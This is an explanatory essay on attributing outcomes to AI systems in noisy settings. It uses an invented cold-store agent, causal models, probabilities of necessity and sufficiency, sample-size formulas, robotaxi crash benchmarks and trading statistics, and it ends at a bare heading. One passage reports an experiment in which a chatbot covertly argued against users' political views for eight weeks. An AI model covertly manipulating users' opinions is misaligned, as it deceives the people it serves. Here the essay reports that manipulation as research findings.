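# Attributing outcomes to an AI system's actions in noisy environments

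## What does it mean to attribute an outcome to an AI system?

Causal attribution means working out how much of an outcome an action produced and how much would have happened anyway. Epidemiologists do it for drugs, climate scientists for heatwaves and courts for injuries. The same problem arises with AI systems, because many of them act in settings where chance also affects the result. A trading program can lose money in a market crash that hurts most traders, and a medical model can recommend the right treatment for a patient who still dies.

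In a hypothetical example, an AI agent, a program built on a language model that acts without a person approving each step, controls the cooling of a cold store. Stock spoils on 5% of nights under the agent and would spoil on 2% under the standard thermostat program. If the stock spoiled last night, did the agent cause it?

People often confuse three questions. The first is whether the agent makes spoilage more frequent, and in the example it does, by three nights in a hundred. The second is whether the agent caused last night's loss. This is harder to establish because the standard controller also loses stock on some nights, and might have done so last night. The third is whether anyone should be held responsible for the loss. The answers can differ, since an agent that halves spoilage over a year can still have ruined one batch, and an owner who took all reasonable care may owe nothing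 for a loss the agent caused.

The agent's causal contribution is the difference its action made to the outcome. A person or institution is responsible if it has to justify its part in that outcome, and liable if it can face a legal sanction for it, such as an order to pay compensation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) treats causation as necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either. A negligence claim, for instance, also needs a duty of care and a breach of it. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can bear neither, since no legal system recognises one as a person and, in their view, it cannot choose to act otherwise. So the agent can be a cause of the spoilage, but investigators have to look to people and companies for someone to answer for it. They also mention that NHS England advises investigators of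 patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. It is better to keep the questions of cause, responsibility and liability separate, since an investigator who cannot speak of causes will struggle to prevent the next incident.

### The cold store in two equations

Here, an outcome is the event or quantity whose cause is in question, defined precisely enough to say whether it occurred. For example, "the stock spoiled" is too vague, but "at least one pallet stayed above 5 °C for two hours between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m." is precise enough. Changing the outcome changes the causal question, even when the suspected cause stays the same. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives the example of the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine, which some countries paused after a few people developed blood clots. Clots turned out to be rarer among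 vaccinated people than in the general population, and attention then moved to one rare kind of clot.

Now let X be the controller in charge, and let C be the heaviest heat load that its cooling can absorb. L is the night's actual heat load, ranked from 0 to 100, so that a load above 95 comes on 5% of nights. R stands for any random draws inside the controller's own software. Y is the outcome, with 1 for spoiled and 0 for sound. Two equations connect them:

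C = f(X, R)

Y = 1 if L > C, and Y = 0 otherwise

If we set R aside for now and assume that the agent's cooling can handle loads up to 95 and the standard controller's can handle loads up to 98, the equations reproduce the 5% and the 2%.

This is a small structural causal model: a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of exogenous noise, meaning the influences on the outcome that the system neither chose nor affected. The noise here is the heat load L, which combines the effects of the weather, the doors that staff left open and the age of the compressor. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the full definition, which adds a graph of which variable depends on which and a probability distribution over the noise. Once the noise and the controller are set, the equations determine everything else. This is a strong assumption. Dawid and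 Musio object that the noise would have to be "fantastically rich" to determine a real outcome completely, and a single number for heat load is a simplification.

The model also defines an intervention as setting a variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with the do-operator, as in do(X = agent). Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, explain it with a barometer. Rain is likely when the needle falls by itself, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of rain, because low air pressure drives both the needle and the rain.

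Low pressure is a confounder because it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating an association that intervening on the supposed cause would not reproduce. A cold store can have a confounder too. Suppose we change the example so that the two controllers are equally good, each losing stock on 6% of hot nights and 1% of cool ones. The manager trusts the agent more and puts it in charge mostly when hot weather is forecast, so 80% of its nights are hot, compared with 20% of the standard controller's. The logged spoilage rate will then be 5% under the agent and 2% under the standard controller, as in the main example, even though the agent made no difference.

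The two figures in the main example therefore have to be rates under intervention. The probability of spoilage is p1 = 0.05 under do(X = agent) and p0 = 0.02 under do(X = standard controller). One way to measure these probabilities would be to choose the controller at random each evening.

### Only one of the two nights happens

Each night has two potential outcomes: what happens to the stock if the agent runs the cooling, and what happens if the standard controller does. The agent's effect on that night is the difference between them. Only one controller runs each night. If the agent ran last night, what would have happened that same night under the standard controller is a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

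People get round the problem all the time, as Holland's example of a light switch shows. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of the cause after one try, because they assume that nothing else was changing and the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Noise breaks that assumption, so if the lamp had been flickering on and off by itself all evening, one flick would prove very little.

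If the standard controller had never lost any stock, a single loss under the agent would be strong evidence against the agent. Because the standard controller loses stock on 2% of nights, a single loss is much weaker evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that the agent spoils stock on 5% of nights or on 2%, like the standard controller. One spoiled night would raise the inspector's probability for the 5% rate from 50% to about 71%, while one night without spoilage would lower it only to about 49%. These probabilities concern the agent's general tendency. Even an inspector who was certain of the 5% rate would not know whether the standard controller would have saved the stock lost on a particular night.

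Holland's statistical solution is to average over many nights, with some under each controller. This gives the effect of the choice of controller on the spoilage rate, but not its effect last night. Engineers can also replay software, which they can't do with a patient or a storm. They run a recorded episode again with one thing changed, but the replay is faithful only if they can also recreate that night's conditions.

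### Luck in the world and luck in the agent

R represents the randomness in the agent's own choices. A language model usually picks each word or action by a random draw from a list of weighted candidates, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. Suppose that on nine nights in ten the agent's cooling copes with loads up to 98, as the standard controller's does, and that on the tenth an unlucky draw produces settings that cope only up to 68. The spoilage rate is again 5% (0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 32%). But a loss on a night with a load of 80 now has a different explanation, because the night was ordinary and the loss came from the unlucky draw.

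L and R are both exogenous in the mathematics, but for attribution it makes sense to reserve the term exogenous noise for L and to count R as part of what the agent did. R affects the stock only through the agent's settings, and the people who build and run the agent can reduce R's influence, which they cannot do with the weather. Similarly, a driver who looks away from the road on one trip in a thousand and crashes is unlucky in a sense, but people would still attribute the crash to the driver rather than to road conditions.

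This kind of luck can have a large effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three openly available models on 500 software repair tasks, repeating each set-up ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The success rate of an identical set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst run. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero did not remove the spread, because servers also vary in how they round numbers and batch requests. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% on all five, so five tries would include both successes and failures on more than a third of the tasks. A stronger model in the study was more consistent, but its results still varied considerably.

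Those figures mix randomness in the model with variation in its surroundings. *Divergent Paths* (2026) separates the two more cleanly. It used AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations, and froze each recorded diagnostic history so that the evidence could not vary while the model repeatedly drew its conclusion. For 17% to 34% of the histories, depending on the model, right and wrong diagnoses each made up less than four-fifths of the results. Measurement can also add noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the scoring function among the sources of randomness, and the equivalent in the cold store would be a faulty thermometer.

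An investigator can treat the agent's luck as a lottery, because the random seed is independent of which course of action would succeed. The seed therefore cannot be a hidden common cause of the agent's actions and the outcome, in the way that low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) relies on this when it compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The argument is sound for the draw as a whole but less secure for any single feature of a run. One draw changes many things at once, so a detour that tends to accompany failure may not have caused it.

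### Compared with what?

So far we have chosen to compare the agent only with the standard controller. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and the thing the AI system is compared with is its baseline. We now add two more invented baselines. One is a skilled human operator, whose cooling can handle loads up to 99. The other is no cooling at all, which leaves the stock sound only on the coldest tenth of nights. The table shows what would have happened to the batch under each baseline in two possible versions of last night. The agent, whose cooling can handle loads up to 95, loses the stock in both versions.

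| Baseline | Nights spoiled | If last night's load was 97 | If last night's load was 98.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | 2% | Stock survives | Stock spoils anyway |
| Skilled operator | 1% | Stock survives | Stock survives |
| No cooling | 90% | Stock spoils anyway | Stock spoils anyway |

At a load of 98.5, the agent caused the loss relative to the skilled operator but not relative to the standard controller. Relative to no cooling, it never causes a loss, and it saves the stock on 85% of nights. These statements are all true because each compares the agent with a different alternative. The statement "the agent caused it" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the alternative.

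The comparison used to attribute an outcome usually depends on a judgement about what ought to have happened. Richens and colleagues describe a patient who dies after a doctor fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require, and another who dies after a passing stranger gives no treatment. Most people compare the doctor's conduct with giving the required treatment and the stranger's with doing nothing, so by those comparisons the doctor harmed the patient and the stranger only failed to help. Custom can also set the comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) considers a diner who leaves no tip, and finds no harm to the waiter in countries where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues regard the freedom to choose the comparison as a strength of their definition, and it is one if whoever makes the choice states it. A vendor will be tempted to compare its agent with no cooling,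 and a claimant to compare it with the best operator in the country.

Naming a baseline does not settle which other conditions belong in the counterfactual. If the night watchman checked the gauges under the standard controller but stopped when the agent arrived, we still have to decide whether the counterfactual night includes his checks. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) describes the same difficulty in lawsuits by public authorities to recover extra health service costs from tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. The companies could reply that smokers die early and so cost less. Courts have usually refused to hear that defence, and have compared the real world with one in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health. The courts chose this comparison as a matter of policy, although an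 honest announcement would not have produced such a world.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The philosopher John Stuart Mill observed in 1843 that the effects of causes are far easier to study than the causes of effects. The statistician Philip Dawid has built much of his work on causality around that remark. He and his colleagues illustrate it with a woman called Ann, who has a headache. In a good clinical trial, headaches cleared within half an hour for 30% of people who took aspirin and 12% of those who did not. If Ann is deciding whether to take aspirin, those two numbers are all she needs, because her question is about the effects of a cause. Now suppose that she took the aspirin and the headache went away. Whether the aspirin cured it is a question about the cause of an effect. The trial can't settle that question directly, because Ann may have been one of the people who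 would have recovered anyway.

The owner of the cold store has to choose a controller for tonight and also work out whether the controller caused last night's loss. For the choice, the owner needs only the two loss rates, 5% and 2%, and other things being equal should switch back to the controller with the lower rate. To attribute last night's loss, the owner needs to know whether it would also have happened under the other controller. The two rates can't settle this because they don't show how many of the nights lost under one controller would also have been lost under the other.

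Courts face the same distinction. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. According to Dawid and Musio, they had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses up to 40 mg and arguable at 80 mg. In the individual test cases, it found insufficient proof that the drug had caused the women's diabetes, and Pfizer won.

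To assess an individual case with a structural causal model, we use what happened to narrow down the noise (the stock spoiled under the agent, so in the simple version of the model the load was above 95), switch the controller to the baseline, and work out the outcome again with the noise unchanged. This gives the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action. Dawid distrusts the step that carries the noise over unchanged. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he accepts that such models work well for effects of causes, but finds "too many ambiguities" when they are applied to causes of effects. He and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed between the two worlds "a matter of imagination rather than science".

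Pearl (2015), in *Causes of Effects and Effects of Causes*, is more hopeful. Combining experimental data with records of ordinary use can confine the probability of necessity to a range, which is sometimes narrow enough to meet a legal standard of proof. Dawid and his co-authors also calculate ranges, so they disagree with Pearl only about how far a model's assumptions can be trusted to narrow them. Those assumptions are easier to check for an AI agent than for Ann or the Lipitor patients, because engineers can inspect its software and test it thousands of times, but the weather outside the cold store is still just as hard to reconstruct.

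## Does the system change how often the outcome happens?

The 5% and 2% in the cold store example are invented. For a real system, someone has to estimate p1 and p0 from data. Counting the nights with spoilage under each controller is easy, but it is harder to make sure that the two sets of nights differ only in the controller and that there are enough nights.

### Choosing the controller by lot

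The safest design is a randomised holdout. A company with many cold stores randomly assigns the agent to some of them, and the others (the holdout) keep the standard controller. Hot weather and old compressors then affect the two groups differently only by chance, so the company can estimate p1 and p0 without listing every confounder. But if staff override the agent on the hottest evenings, the company is measuring the combined effect of the agent and the staff. And if pallets move between stores, stock that warmed up under the agent may spoil in a holdout store and be counted against the standard controller.

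A company with only one store can switch between the controllers from night to night, which online businesses call a switchback experiment. The main source of bias is carryover. A building that the standard controller chilled thoroughly on Monday is still cold on Tuesday, which makes the agent look better than it is. Week-long blocks reduce carryover, especially if the analyst discards the first night of each, but they leave fewer independent comparisons. The order of the blocks should be random. If the agent always ran on weekdays, when lorries deliver and the doors stand open, the comparison would be confounded again.

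### How many nights?

The usual formula for the number of nights needed under each controller is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will find a difference between two equally good controllers one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists.

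Telling a 5% rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 585 nights per controller, and telling 3% from 2% takes roughly 3,820. The number rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates. A single store would need more than three years for the easier comparison and about 21 years for the harder one. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model behind the agent several times, and the result would describe a mixture of old versions.

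With twenty stores, the easier comparison could be finished in about two months if each night's draw assigned ten stores to each controller. If all twenty switched together, a heatwave could occur entirely while one controller was running, and the data would contain much less information than the formula assumes. Two months would also cover only one season.

Taking p0 from years of old records and running only the agent requires fewer nights. If the records fix p0 at exactly 2%, about 233 nights are enough to detect a rate of 5%. This assumes that nothing else has changed since the records began, such as the climate, the stock or the staff.

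If the outcome has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", and it comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Thirty nights without spoilage therefore rule out only rates above about 10%. An agent that spoils stock on 5% of nights would still have about a one in five chance of spoiling none in 30 nights. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 nights in a row without spoilage.

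### Measuring a small effect

Some effects are so small that even a large experiment can barely distinguish them from zero. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

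For an average instead of a rate, the sample-size formula is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the effect in standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 would take about 13,600 people per group. This experiment had about 1,050 per group if the groups were equal, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.085. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to exclude zero. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that covert persuasion had a much smaller effect than the open conversation, but weak evidence that it had any effect.

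The two results also show how much p1 depends on the conditions of use. Most earlier studies assigned people to openly persuasive conversations. Velez and colleagues argue that these studies probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into such conversations.

### When nobody drew lots

Companies often introduce a system at a few sites at a time. Analysts can compare the change at the sites that have the system with the change at those still waiting for it. Suppose spoilage rises from 2% to 6% at the stores that got the agent in June, and from 2% to 3% at the stores still waiting. Judging by the waiting stores, the summer added one point, so the agent's estimated effect is three points rather than four.

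This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which may not be true if managers chose the order in which stores got it. A manager who installs the agent first in stores that have just had a terrible month will probably see an improvement whatever the agent does, because a terrible month is usually partly bad luck. Drawing lots for the order removes this problem and takes little extra work, since the company was going to install the agent everywhere.

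Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results from an old policy's logs, without deploying the new policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The method weights each logged night by the probability that the new policy would have taken the logged action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. The estimated spoilage rate is the sum of the weights of the spoiled nights, divided by the total number of logged nights.

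With the version of the agent that draws poor settings one night in ten, we would expect 1,000 logged nights to include 18 losses in 900 nights with good settings and 32 losses in 100 nights with poor ones. An engineer proposes an update that would draw the poor settings only one night in a hundred. To estimate the update's loss rate from these logs, we weight each loss under good settings by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each loss under poor settings by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The estimate is (18 × 1.1 + 32 × 0.1) / 1,000, or 2.3%, and the company can calculate it without risking any stock.

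Off-policy evaluation fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, because the logs contain no outcomes for those actions to reweight. It is also biased if the recorded probabilities are wrong, or if staff sometimes chose the settings for reasons that aren't in the log. It is harder to use for agents that take many steps, because a run's weight is the product of the weights for its steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of twenty logged steps, the run gets a weight of about a million and dominates the estimate. The method therefore works better for small changes to an agent than for replacing one agent with another.

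### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Researchers comparing an AI system with people can rarely randomise which of them does a task. Trips across Phoenix, for example, are not randomly assigned to human drivers or driverless cars, so studies of driverless cars use a human benchmark, usually built from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night would have taken more than twelve years to cover that distance.

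Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says this is too few to compare deaths, but less severe crashes are common enough to count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. It includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table shows the study's two rates, in crashes per million miles, as given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

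| Outcome | Source | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–76%) |

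The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, and the calculation assumes the human rates are exact. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, for example, where the human rate predicts about 1,023. Chance cannot explain gaps this large, so the serious disputes are about the human benchmark.

One dispute concerns crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction explains only part of the reduction. The problem is worse for minor crashes, because companies have to report scrapes that a private driver would ignore. According to the institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes reported by several companies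 were likely to be police-reportable.

Another analyst might count different crashes as reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written rubric to similar reports. The model classed 26.8% of them as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS data. If Waymo's driverless crash count rose in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 61%.

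Even an outcome that seems objective, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot restart its automated driving, even if the damage is slight. Counting any tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes appear to be ten times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers'. The automated sample had no reversing crashes when only the other vehicle's tow counted.

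The choice of outcome may also explain why two estimates for San Francisco differ so much. Waymo's data show 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The studies cover different years, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable.

Streetsblog USA also calls the human safety bar "way too low". The average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and a regulator might reasonably want a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive one. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It cites an insurance study of about 25 million miles, in which injury claims for its cars were 90% lower than for newer human-driven cars and 92% lower than for all drivers. This partly addresses the objection about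 old cars, but not the one about bad drivers.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury when they crash. In Jang's main comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect how severe crashes look more than how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

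Errors from mismatched units can be as large as any of these effects. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, the US rate in 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's own records count crashed vehicles, so comparing them with the lower figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns of a similar mismatch in its own estimate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. The incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while the miles came only from California.

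The benchmark also changes between releases. In Waymo's previous release, with data to March 2026, the human injury rate was 3.91 instead of 3.77. Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, and the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, so p0 changes when Waymo expands into new areas. Waymo's p1 is also an average over every version of the software that has driven without a human.

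All these rates count crashes regardless of fault. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the automated vehicle was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, which makes abrupt braking a less likely explanation for that pattern. The driver behind probably contributed more than the software to many of the remaining crashes.

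### Skill and luck in trading

A trading agent produces a result every day, but markets are so noisy that the results are weak evidence of its skill. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above a baseline divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The baseline should be an investment of similar risk, such as an index fund. Otherwise a rising market will make almost any agent that buys shares look skilled.

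To test whether the average excess return is really above zero, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. The standard error is the yearly standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years, so:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as significant. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is respectable, needs 16 years to reach it. An agent with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and a three-month trial would detect only an agent with a ratio of at least 4. Recording prices every minute doesn't help, because the precision of the average return depends on how long the trial lasts. Running the same agent a hundred times over the same three months would average out the agent's own randomness, but every run would still share the same market.

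Competitions add a selection problem. If twenty agents with no skill trade independently, the chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2 is about 37%, and people will hear about that agent's results. The formula also assumes that past returns are typical. An agent that earns small, steady profits by taking on the risk of a rare crash will have an excellent Sharpe ratio until the crash comes.

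AI traders have done less well in longer tests. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested strategies built on language models over two decades and more than 100 stocks. The advantages reported in earlier studies, which used short periods and few stocks, shrank markedly. Historical tests may even favour such models, because their training data can include accounts of the events they are supposed to predict.

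### From a rate to a case

Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries because of its cars. The number is the 1,023 injury crashes that the human rate predicts minus the 182 that happened, so it estimates crashes, not people. Nobody can identify those people. The totals would be the same if Waymo's cars had prevented 841 crashes and caused none, or if they had prevented 1,000 and caused 159 that human drivers would not have had. Similarly, the cold store's 5% and 2% are consistent with an agent that ruins stock on 3% of nights and never saves any that the standard controller would lose, or with one that ruins stock on 5% of nights and saves it on another 2%.

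## Would this outcome have happened without the system?

If we could see what would have happened to the stock each night under both controllers, we could sort the nights into four types. The stock spoils under both controllers on a doomed night and under neither on a safe night. It spoils only under the agent on a harmed night, and only under the standard controller on a rescued night. *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000) uses the same four types. However complicated the exogenous noise is, it can affect a yes-or-no outcome only by determining which type of night it is.

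A batch lost under the agent would either have been lost anyway (a doomed night) or have survived without the agent (a harmed night). The number of losses attributable to the agent is therefore the number that fell on harmed nights.

### Three probabilities of causation

Let X be 1 if the agent ran and 0 if the standard controller did. Y is still 1 if the stock spoiled, and Y1 and Y0 are the night's potential outcomes under the agent and under the standard controller. Pearl's three probabilities of causation are:

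PN = P(Y0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0)

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability of necessity (PN) is the proportion of nights on which the standard controller would have saved the stock, among nights when the agent ran and the stock spoiled. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the proportion on which the agent would have ruined the stock, among nights when the standard controller ran and the stock survived. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the proportion of harmed nights among all nights.

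The three are linked. A harmed night appears in the log either as a loss under the agent or as a sound night under the standard controller, so:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

### From two rates to three probabilities

Let d, h, r and s be the proportions of doomed, harmed, rescued and safe nights. The agent loses stock on doomed and harmed nights, so p1 = d + h. The standard controller loses it on doomed and rescued nights, so p0 = d + r. These two equations don't determine the four proportions, and calculating PN from them requires two assumptions.

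Exogeneity means the choice of controller is unrelated to the type of night, as it would be if the owner drew lots. The nights the agent ran then have the same mix of types as all nights. The agent's losses are the doomed and harmed nights, so PN = h/(d + h), or h/p1. By the same reasoning, the standard controller's sound nights are harmed or safe, so PS = h/(h + s), or h/(1 − p0).

Monotonicity is the assumption that the agent never prevents a loss that would have occurred without it. There are then no rescued nights, so r = 0, d = p0 and h = p1 − p0. Substituting for h gives:

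PNS = p1 − p0

PN = (p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − p0/p1

PS = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

In the cold store, 1,000 nights would include 20 doomed, 30 harmed and 950 safe ones. PNS is 0.03, PN is 30/50 or 0.60, and PS is 30/980 or about 0.03. If the stock spoiled last night under the agent, there is a 60% chance that the standard controller would have saved it. Monotonicity holds in the two-equation model of the store because any heat load too great for the standard controller is also too great for the agent.

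1 − p0/p1 is called the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), regard that name as a misnomer because a ratio of two rates is only a statistic until exogeneity and monotonicity have both been justified. The owner can ensure exogeneity by assigning the controller at random, but no trial design can ensure monotonicity.

### Why a rare loss can have a necessary cause but no sufficient one

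A PN of 0.60 is consistent with a PS of 0.03 because the two have different denominators. PN divides the number of harmed nights by the number of nights on which the agent lost stock, which is also small. PS divides it by the number of sound nights under the standard controller, which is nearly all of that controller's nights. PS can never exceed p1/(1 − p0), so it has to be small whenever the outcome is rare under the agent, but PN can still be close to 1. If the standard controller lost stock on only one night in a thousand, PN would rise to 0.98 and PS would be only about 0.05.

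Hannart and colleagues describe someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would have been unhurt without the shot, so PN is close to 1. PS, which measures how reliably an action brings about its effect, is close to 0 because a bullet fired like that almost never hits anyone. A court trying the shooter cares about PN, while someone choosing a policy to prevent future injuries also needs PS.

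PNS can be misleading for rare outcomes. Hannart and Naveau (2017) point out in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* that PNS is never larger than PN or PS, so a low value doesn't rule out a causal link. The cold store's PNS is only 0.03, although any given loss probably wouldn't have happened without the agent. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) also shows that a reasonably strong explanation of a rare event is evidence that the cause was necessary, but PS can be small even when the explanation scores close to the maximum.

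All three numbers depend on how the outcome is defined. Suppose the outcome is at least one loss in a month of 30 independent nights. Its probability is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, under the agent and 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, under the standard controller. PN falls to 0.42 and PS rises to 0.61. The agent is less likely to have been necessary, because the standard controller often loses a batch in a month too, but much more likely to be sufficient. Hannart and colleagues found the same shift for the European heatwave of 2003 when they lengthened the period in which it could occur.

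### What if the agent sometimes saves the stock?

Monotonicity is often doubtful for an AI agent. Suppose the agent chills the store before a forecast delivery, which the standard controller never does. It might save stock on some nights when the standard controller would lose it, and ruin stock on others by misreading the forecast. The table gives the number of nights of each type in 1,000 for three invented agents, all of which would produce the rates of 5% and 2%.

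| Type of night | Agent never rescues stock | Agent sometimes does | Agent always does when the standard controller would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmed | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Rescued | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Safe | 950 | 940 | 930 |
| PN | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

With the rates fixed, each extra night the agent rescues requires an extra night it harms. A vendor may defend the agent by saying that it also saves batches, but if that is true, it is more likely that the agent caused any particular loss. The defence may still be good when the owner is choosing a controller, but it doesn't help show that the agent didn't cause the loss of last night's batch.

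Without monotonicity, the rates confine PN only to a range. Harmed nights must make up at least p1 − p0 of all nights. They cannot exceed p1, since the agent loses stock on all of them, or 1 − p0, since the standard controller keeps it sound on all of them. Dividing by p1 gives the bounds that Tian and Pearl derive for exogenous actions:

max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

For the cold store, PN lies between 0.60 and 1, PS between about 0.031 and 0.051, and PNS between 0.03 and 0.05. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

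Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) calculate a PN between 0.60 and 1 for Ann, whose headache went away after she took aspirin, in *The Probability of Causation*. This matches the cold store's range because the recovery rates, 30% with aspirin and 12% without, have the same ratio as 5% and 2%. A ratio above two guarantees a PN above one half, which is why some courts look for a doubling of risk. A smaller ratio does not show that PN is below one half, because the attributable fraction is only the lower bound.

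### Two coins with the same results

Sometimes the rates leave PN completely undetermined. Let X and U each be the result of a fair coin toss, and compare two models:

Y = U

Y = X xor U

The second rule, Y = X xor U, makes Y equal to 1 when X and U differ. For example, X could be a player's call of heads or tails, U the side the coin lands on, and Y = 1 a loss. The player then loses by calling the wrong side, whereas under Y = U the player loses whenever the coin lands on a particular side, whatever the call.

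The player loses half the time under either rule and with either call, so p1 = p0 = 0.5. But under Y = U, changing the call never changes the result, so PN is 0. Under Y = X xor U, every loss would have been a win with the other call, so PN is 1. Even a randomised trial with a billion tosses couldn't distinguish the rules if it recorded only the call and the result. At these rates, the bounds on PN are 0 and 1.

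Of the four types, Y = U produces only doomed and safe tosses, and Y = X xor U produces only harmed and rescued ones. An action can therefore decide every result and still have an average effect of zero. A trading agent that bets at random on prices rising or falling could be like this. Its choice of direction makes no difference to its average return, but it determines whether each bet wins. We know this from how the bet pays out, not from the win rate.

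### Adding the records of ordinary use

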